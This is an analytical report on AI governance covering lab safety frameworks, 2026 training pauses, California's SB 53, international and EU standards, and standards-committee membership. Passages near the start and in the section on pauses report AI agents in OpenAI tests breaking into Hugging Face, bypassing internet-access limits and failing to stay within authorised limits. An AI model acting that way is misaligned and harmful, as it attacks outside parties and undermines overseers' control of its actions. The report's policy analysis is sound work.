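OpenAI's framework bases its safeguards on test results, but this break-in happened during a test. A lab could follow such a rule exactly and still cause harm while testing which safeguards it needed, so the incident looks more like a gap in the framework than a plain breach of it. The incident also shows a limit to self-regulation's main advantage, which is that staff can see what outsiders can't. OpenAI's staff had access to the logs and still took a week after the attack ended to reach their conclusion.

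### Pauses in the second half of 2026

OpenAI's next actions are the best evidence that a lab can restrain itself. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

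OpenAI presumably gave up a good deal by making these decisions, and no regulator seems to have ordered them. They are some evidence that labs will sometimes put safety ahead of a release.

The pauses are weaker evidence for the framework. The August pause was partly a response to a threshold, because OpenAI had just failed to rule out Critical capability in Astra, but it also followed the break-in. The September pause followed an incident. In each case OpenAI decided what to stop and when it would be safe to resume, and it was rewriting its framework at the time. So an outsider can't easily tell whether the rules produced the restraint or whether worried executives would have done the same anyway. The difference matters because executives can be replaced or become less worried.

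Anthropic later did something similar. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional pledge nine months earlier but held models back anyway. The pause applies to general release, however, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

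In that respect, both companies did more than they had promised. Earlier in the year, each had said it would support an option to slow down or pause frontier development. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals depended on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and no company promised to go first. Within months, both had stopped some of their work without waiting for others to do the same. A voluntary pause can prevent harm while it lasts, but rivals and the public can't rely on it because the lab can end it at any time.

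### Which developers have a framework?

How widely lab self-regulation applies depends on how many developers have a framework. The table covers the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| Developer | Home | Signed in Seoul | Published framework by mid-2026 | Index grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | B- |
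| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | US | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | US | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | F |
| Mistral | France | Yes | No full framework | F |

All five American developers have a published framework, and none of the three Chinese developers does. The Chinese developers still work under national laws and technical standards, and the institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades to that environment. It also credits Z.ai with some measures against threats from models used inside the company. But outsiders have no published framework to hold these companies to.

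The four developers without a full framework all release open models, which anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter, tighten access or withdraw the model when it discovers a danger. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can do none of these things, so an open developer has a greater need for a rule that it applies before release. The institute chose these companies largely because they are at or near the frontier, so their lack of a full framework matters more than it would if their models were far behind the leaders.

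Counting frameworks also overstates how widespread self-regulation is, because some frameworks have little effect on the labs that wrote them. The index finds that xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model, and judges those thresholds effectively non-binding.

METR's list of 12 companies includes some outside the index that are better known for other products, such as Nvidia and the South Korean search company NAVER. So the practice of writing frameworks has spread well beyond the labs that invented it, even if the strictest contents haven't. Law may be part of the reason, since the institute observes that the five American developers published fuller versions as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

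### When the law enforces a company's own rules

California has gone furthest in giving these documents legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that they have 30 days to report any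 major change to the framework.

So SB 53 requires a large developer to have rules and follow them, but not to meet anyone else's. The developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but the law doesn't name a standard it must meet or set a maximum level of risk. A lab with very lax rules can comply if it publishes them and follows them.

This arrangement makes precise promises risky. Suppose one lab writes that outsiders will test every new model for 30 days before release, and another writes that it will seek outside testing "as appropriate". If both release a model after ten days of testing, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't. A company's lawyers may well advise it to use vaguer wording, like the second lab's. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own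 framework, which gives lawyers another reason to be careful.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework. One fine won't deter a lab that expects to gain more than $1 million from an early release, though a public lawsuit might worry it more. Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach. But the law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue if their employer retaliates. That should make breaches easier to detect, because employees are often the only people who could notice one.

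SB 53 also lets companies weaken their rules. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge nearly eight weeks after the law took effect. A developer with a very large model but less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework, although it must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

The legislature left compulsory outside audits out of SB 53 after the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, said in February that audits might return under the next governor. They returned in a different form in September, when Newsom signed two laws described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent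 audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

The register imposes an outside standard on auditors, not on labs. An auditor who checks a frontier developer against SB 53 will still be checking it largely against the developer's own framework, because the state law refers to that framework. The audit could reveal that a lab ignored its rules, which would be a real improvement on self-assessment, but it would not show whether the rules were any good.

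New York's RAISE Act follows the same basic approach, requiring large developers to publish their own safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its main duties don't yet apply as of December 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws among state measures in force or due to take effect. More state laws can increase the number of officials watching a lab and the penalties it faces, but they don't strengthen a weak framework if each state enforces whatever the lab has written.

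The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it needs no special AI law. If a lab falsely claimed that outsiders tested every model before release, the FTC could argue that customers had relied on that claim. It would have a much weaker case against a lab that never made the promise, or that openly withdrew it before releasing the model. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, though an investigation doesn't establish that any of them deceived anyone.

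State enforcement may not last in its present form. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI and aims for a single national policy. Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard. If the federal government replaced the state laws with weaker rules or none, most frameworks would go back to being promises that the labs enforce themselves.

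## How far do international AI standards reach?

Ignoring an ISO standard is not in itself grounds for suing a company, although California can sue a large developer for ignoring the developer's own safety framework. A standard's reach depends on who insists that companies follow it and for which activities.

### From voluntary text to obligation

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop governments from using product rules to keep out imports. Cihon explains that a member country that regulates a product must use the international standard if one exists and is effective and appropriate. This applies to existing laws too, so if ISO published a standard for testing delivery robots, other countries could challenge a national test that had been in force for years.

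However, the agreement doesn't oblige a country to regulate delivery robots, and countries rarely enforce it through formal disputes. Cihon cites WTO figures from 2015 of some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes. He adds that few of the disputes ended successfully, though countries may settle some concerns informally.

The agreement covers only products and the processes tied to them. This rules out standards for training experiments and may also exclude much of what AI labs sell, because most customers never receive a copy of the model and instead send requests to the lab's computers. Legal scholars disagree about whether the agreement covers digital goods with no physical form. Cihon cites Oddenino, who thinks it could apply to cybersecurity standards, and Fleuter, who classes digital products as services, which would put them outside it. Cihon also reads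 the agreement as letting a government depart from an international standard when urgent safety or national security problems arise, and a government could easily describe advanced AI in those terms.

The agreement can even work against safety. If the international standard on AI testing were weak, exporters could cite it to challenge a country that required stricter tests.

A government can avoid these difficulties by writing a standard into its own law. Cihon lists Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea among the countries whose regulations refer to international standards. He found regulations that made ISO standards compulsory but none that did the same for IEEE standards, which supports the view that governments prefer ISO and IEC. National law is the strongest of the routes because a state can inspect and fine, and a legislature can extend the law to cover research.

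The weakness of international AI standards is that each country sets its own rules. Governments may keep theirs light to attract AI companies, even if no company threatens to leave. Researchers have rarely observed such races to the bottom in other industries, but Cihon thought the stakes in AI made one more likely. Companies that face strict rules at home can also push for them abroad. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same rules.

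Governments also use standards in purchasing. Public bodies in the EU must draw on European or international standards where these exist. In the US Department of Defense, according to Cihon, individual managers choose whether to use a standard for a software project. If they do, they cite it in the request for bids, write it into the contract and check the contractor's work against it. The department tells managers to tailor one common engineering standard by removing whatever doesn't fit the project, so a contractor may follow only part of it.

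Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. A buyer can ask for almost anything, but will mostly ask about risks to itself. A hospital that buys a medical chatbot wants accurate advice and wants patient records kept private. It has little reason to ask whether the lab's next model, still in training, could help someone attack a power grid.

Following a standard can also lower a company's insurance premiums and help it defend a lawsuit. Companies can be liable for research too, since an experiment can harm outsiders, as happened when agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. Still, the incentive may be small. If certification takes $500,000 off a lab's premium, the lab will pay $200,000 for the certificate, but it won't delay a release worth $20 million a month to get the discount. A company also can't pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't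 increase with harm beyond that amount.

Certification doesn't bind anyone on its own, but it makes each of these routes easier to use, because a customer or insurer who can't inspect a lab can ask for a certificate instead.

| Route | Physical product containing AI | Model that customers use online | Research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement | Yes | Disputed | No |
| National law | Yes | Yes | Only if the legislature extends the law that far |
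| Procurement and customer contracts | If the buyer asks | If the buyer asks | Rarely, since buyers mostly ask about what they are buying |
| Insurance and liability | Yes | Yes | Mainly after harm to an outsider |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, and decide how to treat those risks. The organisation must also keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls on subjects such as data quality, and an organisation can omit a control if it gives a reason.

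A certificate means that an outside auditor examined a defined part of the organisation and found that its management system met these requirements. It doesn't show that a model is safe, because the auditor need not test any model for dangerous capabilities and the standard sets no maximum level of risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), points out that risk management is only one component of a management standard like this one.

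The defined part can be narrow. Amazon's certificate, from late 2024, covered several named services, including one that lets customers use models from various developers. Those customers could learn something from the certificate about how Amazon ran the service, but not how each developer had trained its model.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Thirteen months later, it withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. The standard did not prevent this, because it requires a company to have a policy and review it but leaves most of the content to the company. An auditor might reasonably check whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure for the change, and Anthropic could pass that check.

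Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees considered adopters of ISO/IEC 42001 to be exceptions. But ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, shows how widely an older management standard can spread. Cihon reports that it had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017. ISO 14001 had about nine times as many that year.

By 2019, American companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had adopted ISO data security standards for their cloud services. This is good evidence that standards reach widely. Alibaba Cloud still had no published safety framework in mid-2026, but it had accepted an international security standard years earlier.

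But business customers want their suppliers to have good security because a leak could expose the customers' data, so Cihon classes ISO/IEC 27001 with coordination standards. Its spread is therefore weak evidence that labs would accept a costly rule that mainly protects strangers. ISO/IEC 42001 falls somewhere in between. Customers may care that a supplier manages its AI carefully, since a bad product would hurt them, but few would pay extra to reduce the risk that somebody else uses the model to make a weapon.

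The security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, is still useful to safety experts because a lab has to protect its model weights from theft. But a certificate is relevant only if the audit covered the computers that hold the weights, not just the systems that store customers' data.

### Europe's AI Act gives standards legal force

The European Union has done much more than customers to promote AI standards. Its AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The Act covers anyone who puts such a system into service in the EU, wherever they are based.

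The European Commission starts the process by sending the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements the standards must support and sets a deadline. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) traces the AI request, which the Commission adopted in May 2023. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in which over 1,000 experts take part.

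After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and follows a cited standard on record-keeping. An inspector presumes that the company's records comply with the law unless there is evidence otherwise. A competitor may keep its records differently, but it then has to show that its method satisfies the law's general wording. The standard is voluntary, but most companies would probably follow it because that is safer. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so good records wouldn't help the company if its software discriminated against older applicants.

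### The standards arrive late

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and a later request extended it to August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip the final vote if members had approved the draft at the enquiry stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with members' comments in the next version. The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. A standard could therefore gain legal force with faults that members had already pointed out.

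The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July as the first standard to support the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that a company that implements the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

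In November 2025, JTC 21 had 40 projects finished or under way, and Hennessy and Mügge counted 31 that it intended to become harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their members for enquiry in May 2026. A standard on logging, the automatic records a system keeps of its own operation, was also still a draft that July, according to the listing in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

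By then, European lawmakers had postponed the duties these standards were meant to support. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission adopts its request for AI standards |
| April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
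| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC allow AI standards to skip the final vote |
| July 12, 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| July 27, 2026 | Digital Omnibus takes effect |
| August 2, 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
| October 14, 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 |
| December 2, 2027 | New start for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement |
| August 2, 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

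Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports two reasons stated in the new law for the postponement: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the Act. Cihon expected governments to lend their power to standards, but in this case waiting for the standards also helped delay a binding law by 16 months.

Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A company could start selling recruitment software to private employers in November 2027 and stay outside these requirements as long as it avoided a major redesign.

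Lawmakers learned from the episode and set fixed dates for the duties instead of making them conditional on the standards, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. If human oversight, for example, still has no cited standard in December 2027, companies will have to comply without one. They will then have a strong reason to want JTC 21 to finish, including those whose delegates might otherwise have been in no hurry.

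### A European text instead of an international one

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both describe how an organisation should manage its AI, but only EN 18286, the European standard, now carries a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt international standards, with or without changes, instead of writing their own. Those standards can become harmonised if they fit the law. Hennessy and Mügge found that about 20 of the 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or was developing in November 2025 also counted towards the planned European ones.

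One likely reason for a separate text is that the two kinds of standard address risks to different people. ISO 31000, the general international risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which in practice usually means the objectives of the organisation using it. The AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside that organisation. A recruitment software company might meet all its objectives, with high sales and no lost lawsuits, while treating thousands of applicants unfairly.

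This complicates the advice to join ISO and IEC. An expert who spent years improving ISO/IEC 42001 would have influenced a text that companies in any country can adopt, but would not have directly influenced the one the Commission cited. Some experts sit on both SC 42 and JTC 21, which takes even more time.

The European standard may still affect how companies work outside the EU. An American company that sells recruitment software in the EU has to meet the Act's requirements there, and it might find it simpler to run one quality management system everywhere than a separate one for Europe. The standard would then shape its work even in countries with no AI law. But a company could also keep a product out of Europe, and no one can tell yet which choice will be more common, since the duties haven't started.

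### General-purpose models have separate rules

EN 18286 is mainly for companies that sell high-risk systems or put them into service. A general-purpose model, such as one behind ChatGPT, isn't a high-risk system just because it is powerful. Lawmakers gave these models their own chapter of the AI Act late in the negotiations. Since August 2, 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that they can turn to a voluntary code of practice for detailed guidance.

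The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and following one would give a developer the same kind of presumption. But the Commission's request concerns the requirements for high-risk systems, and the first standard it has cited is also about those systems.

Standards for high-risk systems can still affect a lab indirectly. A lab that sells its own recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If another company builds the tool on the lab's model, that company has the provider's duties and will probably need information from the lab to fulfil them. In both cases the duties arise because the model is used for recruitment, so they don't require anyone to find out whether it could also help make a biological weapon.

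AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fit this scheme badly. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that most of them count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, because the high-risk classification usually depends on intended use. An agent sold as a general office assistant could be very good at breaking into computers without being classed as high-risk. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market. So the EU's standards have the force that ISO standards lack, but they don't cover early research either.

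### What standards would add to safety frameworks

A standard could still be useful to a frontier lab if it were more demanding than the lab's own framework. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with several international risk standards. These included ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, ISO and IEC's guide to writing about safety in standards, and a medical device standard. They mostly left out ISO/IEC 42001.

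They found that the frameworks contain too little about risk itself. A lab's threshold usually describes something a model can do, while a risk standard covers how likely harm is, how severe it would be and how the organisation knows. In aviation, for instance, regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Most labs' thresholds describe a scenario to avoid and are not based on a figure of this kind.

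This makes it hard to compare the thresholds within a single framework. Suppose a lab calls a model "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. Crossing the biology threshold might add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Crossing the cybersecurity threshold might add a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that killed 1,000, or 10 expected deaths a year. The same label would then cover two risks that differ tenfold, and the lab might apply equally strong safeguards to both without noticing the difference.

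These numbers are invented, and a lab would struggle to produce real ones. Aviation engineers have data from many millions of flights. A lab that copied their approach might invent a probability when an honest description would be better. But the standards also permit qualitative criteria. They call for the organisation to justify its choice and explain how it dealt with uncertainty, which a lab could do without claiming to know the odds of a catastrophe.

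The standards would also make labs look for risks more widely. A framework normally starts from a few risks that the lab has already chosen, while under ISO 31000 an organisation should search for sources of risk, possible events and gaps in its own knowledge. A lab that followed this advice before July 2026 might have asked what its agents could do to outsiders during a hacking test, though it might still have missed the danger.

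The standards also call for senior managers to provide enough staff and money for risk management, which most of the frameworks leave unclear or don't mention. Organisations are expected to check how well their safeguards work and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the medical device standard, a manufacturer that wants to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically examine how the differences between the two could cause harm. Labs likewise use a new model's resemblance to earlier ones to decide how much testing it needs, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether labs examine the differences in this way.

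### Frontier risks that the standards leave abstract

A lab couldn't simply replace its framework with a standard, because ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 describe how to look for risks but don't list them. A lab could follow both, record "misuse" as a risk, give reasons for its severity rating, and never test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. The lab would find that omission harder to justify under a framework that names biological weapons.

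Risk standards also begin with a system's intended purpose and the setting in which people will use it. This works for a heart monitor, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer can't foresee most of what customers will do with it. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that this approach could apply better to a lab's internal use of its models, where the lab knows the setting.

Several practices they consider important for frontier AI come from the labs. The standards rarely mention having outsiders stress-test a system, and the general ones don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. The standards also usually leave out the low-effort early tests that labs use to decide when to run more thorough ones. Safeguards such as filtering out dangerous requests, or releasing a model in stages so that others can prepare, are also rare in AI risk standards. ISO and IEC do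 have separate documents on techniques like fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, but researchers have hardly explored how well these techniques work for frontier AI.

The comparison covers only texts, so it can't show which approach makes a lab safer. A lab may do more internally than its framework mentions, as Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge several times. Some of them work for organisations involved in standards, including the Standards Council of Canada, and may be inclined to see value in standards. But they are frank about the standards' faults, and their conclusion that a frontier standard should combine the two approaches seems reasonable.

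Auditors can't certify a lab against ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, because both contain guidance rather than requirements. They can certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard gives less detail on how to analyse a particular risk. It is therefore easier for customers to demand ISO/IEC 42001 than the two standards that would teach a lab more about risk.

SC 42 could fill the gap with a standard written for frontier models. Hennessy and Mügge place most of its 82 projects in November 2025 under vocabulary, operation, engineering, governance and ethics. Dangerous capabilities had no heading of their own, though an individual project could touch on them. The European request covers cybersecurity in the sense of protecting an AI system from attackers, while the cyber thresholds in the labs' frameworks concern the harm a system could do to others.

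## Do safety experts control what either process decides?

To control a rule, experts need to know the subject, have some say in the final decision, and be free to argue against their employers' interests. Many people meet only one or two of these conditions. A safety researcher at a lab may know a new model better than anyone but have no vote on its release. A national delegation can vote on an ISO standard without knowing much about AI. A retired professor can say what she likes in a working group but may never have seen the models she is writing about.

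Safety experts do not make the final decision in either process. At ISO and IEC, experts draft the standards and countries vote on them. At the labs, specialists advise the senior executives who decide. Any control experts have therefore comes from influencing those voters and executives.

### Influence at ISO and IEC

Büthe and Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* that a country's influence over standards depends on whether its own standards organisations can provide information in time and speak with a single voice, rather than on the size of its economy. The book's chapter on ISO and IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, explains that the procedures reward countries that get involved early and without opposition. Büthe and Mattli therefore expect countries to do better if their organisations coordinate at home and form a clear hierarchy.

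Suppose German engineers hear about a planned standard for testing AI agents before anyone has drafted it. They agree on a text at home and send a delegate to present it. American companies find out six months later, and two rival associations bring different proposals. By then the working group is editing the German text, and the Americans have to persuade everyone else to remove parts of it. The Germans have an advantage even if the American engineers know more about AI agents.

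Cihon adapted this account into four requirements for influencing a standard: technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institution works. He thought AI researchers already had the expertise and the money but didn't know what the committees were doing or how to intervene.

Büthe and Mattli surveyed manufacturing firms in five countries in 2001 and 2002. They found that 87% of American firms and 95% of European firms expected standards to be increasingly international. Most European firms also agreed that standards *should* be developed primarily at the international level, while American firms were almost evenly split. This difference is what one would expect if the American system, in which many private organisations compete to write standards, fits badly with ISO and IEC.

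But the survey answers are indirect evidence of influence. An American firm might dislike international standards simply because its products already meet American ones. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) reports that the wider project included surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, though the project also covered international accounting rules.

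The same article finds that governments play little part in this kind of rule-making, but this may not hold for AI. The United States and China had both made international AI standards a priority by 2019, and Cihon expected the committees to become more political, as the committees for 5G mobile networks had.

If Büthe and Mattli are right, safety researchers would need more than superior knowledge of AI safety to influence an international standard. They would also have to join early, agree among themselves, and then persuade the rest of their national committee, which might include 40 companies, before anyone abroad hears their argument.

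### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

It is hard to find out who sits on JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct forbids people at meetings from revealing who else was there. For *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143.

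| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or unstated | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate participants worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European companies had only one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

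Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, so it has an interest in finding a lot of it. It acknowledges that its list is incomplete and relies on what people say about themselves, but sees no reason to expect a bias. Consultants could be overrepresented, though, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and may be more likely than academics to advertise their committee work.

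The effect of any bias depends on the size of the committee, which is also uncertain. The European Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300. If there were 200 and none of the other 57 worked for a company or a consultancy, people from companies and consultancies would still make up 39% of the committee. With 300 members, the minimum would be 26%. Hennessy and Mügge's later figure of over 1,000 would lower it to 8%, too low to support much of a conclusion.

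The best evidence is probably the Commission's own reply, in which it accepted that most participants come from industry. The Commission chose to rely on this process, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It defended the balance, arguing that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and said that civil society was better represented than in other work on product safety.

Safety specialists do take part. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, including representatives of consumer groups, trade unions and a children's rights organisation. People from SaferAI, which scored the labs' frameworks, attended as members of national delegations.

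A corporate delegate may be an excellent engineer, but her company pays her to be there and will probably object if she argues for a rule that would delay its products.

### One company in several delegations

A company with offices in several countries can pay to join each country's national standards body and ask to put employees on its delegation. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, so a company that helps set five countries' positions can influence five votes. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies do this. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that companies may also pay consultants to represent them where they have no office, and that these consultants don't have to say publicly whose interests they represent.

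This can also distort the search for consensus. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries supporting similar opinions, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager". Suppose 12 experts from 12 countries are active in a working group, and four work for the same company. If all four praise a clause, the group's leader sees support from a third of the countries, although only one employer has taken a position.

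Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at the national committees that publish their membership lists. Companies made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society, and one in five were academics. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. Delegation leaders have to present their country's agreed position, but one expert said they could still weaken it by how they put it.

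The larger group doesn't always get its way, however. When JTC 21 began work on quality management, American companies pushed for it to use ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected that this standard was about organisations, while the AI Act was about products. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. Europe now has a separate standard, EN 18286.

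The law supported the objectors, and the Commission agreed that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't match the Act. According to an expert who sat on both committees, nobody in SC 42, where no law set the aim, had challenged the definition of risk that caused much of the trouble. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay.

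Companies have another advantage at the start. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A lab could submit its safety framework in the same way. The people with the best chance of shaping an international rule on dangerous capabilities may therefore be those who have already written one for their employer.

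### AI labs on the national committees

In 2019, Cihon found that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and that none sat on the British one.

The American committee belongs to INCITS, a standards developer for information technology. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* listed 42 participants in April 2024, including Amazon, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with several government agencies and two universities. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. The list did include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, which had also paid for Cihon's report.

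The list may be incomplete. It omits Google, but a Google employee was the committee's vice chair by November 2025, according to INCITS's *AI*. A Microsoft employee was the committee's international representative.

The British committee has changed more. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that its members included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft by January 2025. BSI's *ART/1* shows that the committee also covers SC 42 and JTC 21, so a member can follow the international and European work through one committee.

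Large technology companies have therefore joined, while some of the labs with the most relevant safety knowledge seem to have mostly stayed away. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that firms such as OpenAI have no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it, because their models work without international standards. The same labs do take part when a standard helps their products. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have employees on the technical committee of AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agent standards, and Anthropic's representative chairs the committee.

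That may be changing for safety too. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June that INCITS would develop a framework for the risks of the most advanced models, including the risk that they help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group, publicly supported the project. An outside researcher should be able to achieve the most in a new group like this, since nobody has settled the text. But the Forum's members can also join early, and they already have frameworks to submit.

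### When lab safety staff disagree with management

The test of safety researchers' control inside a lab is what happens when they want something that management doesn't.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

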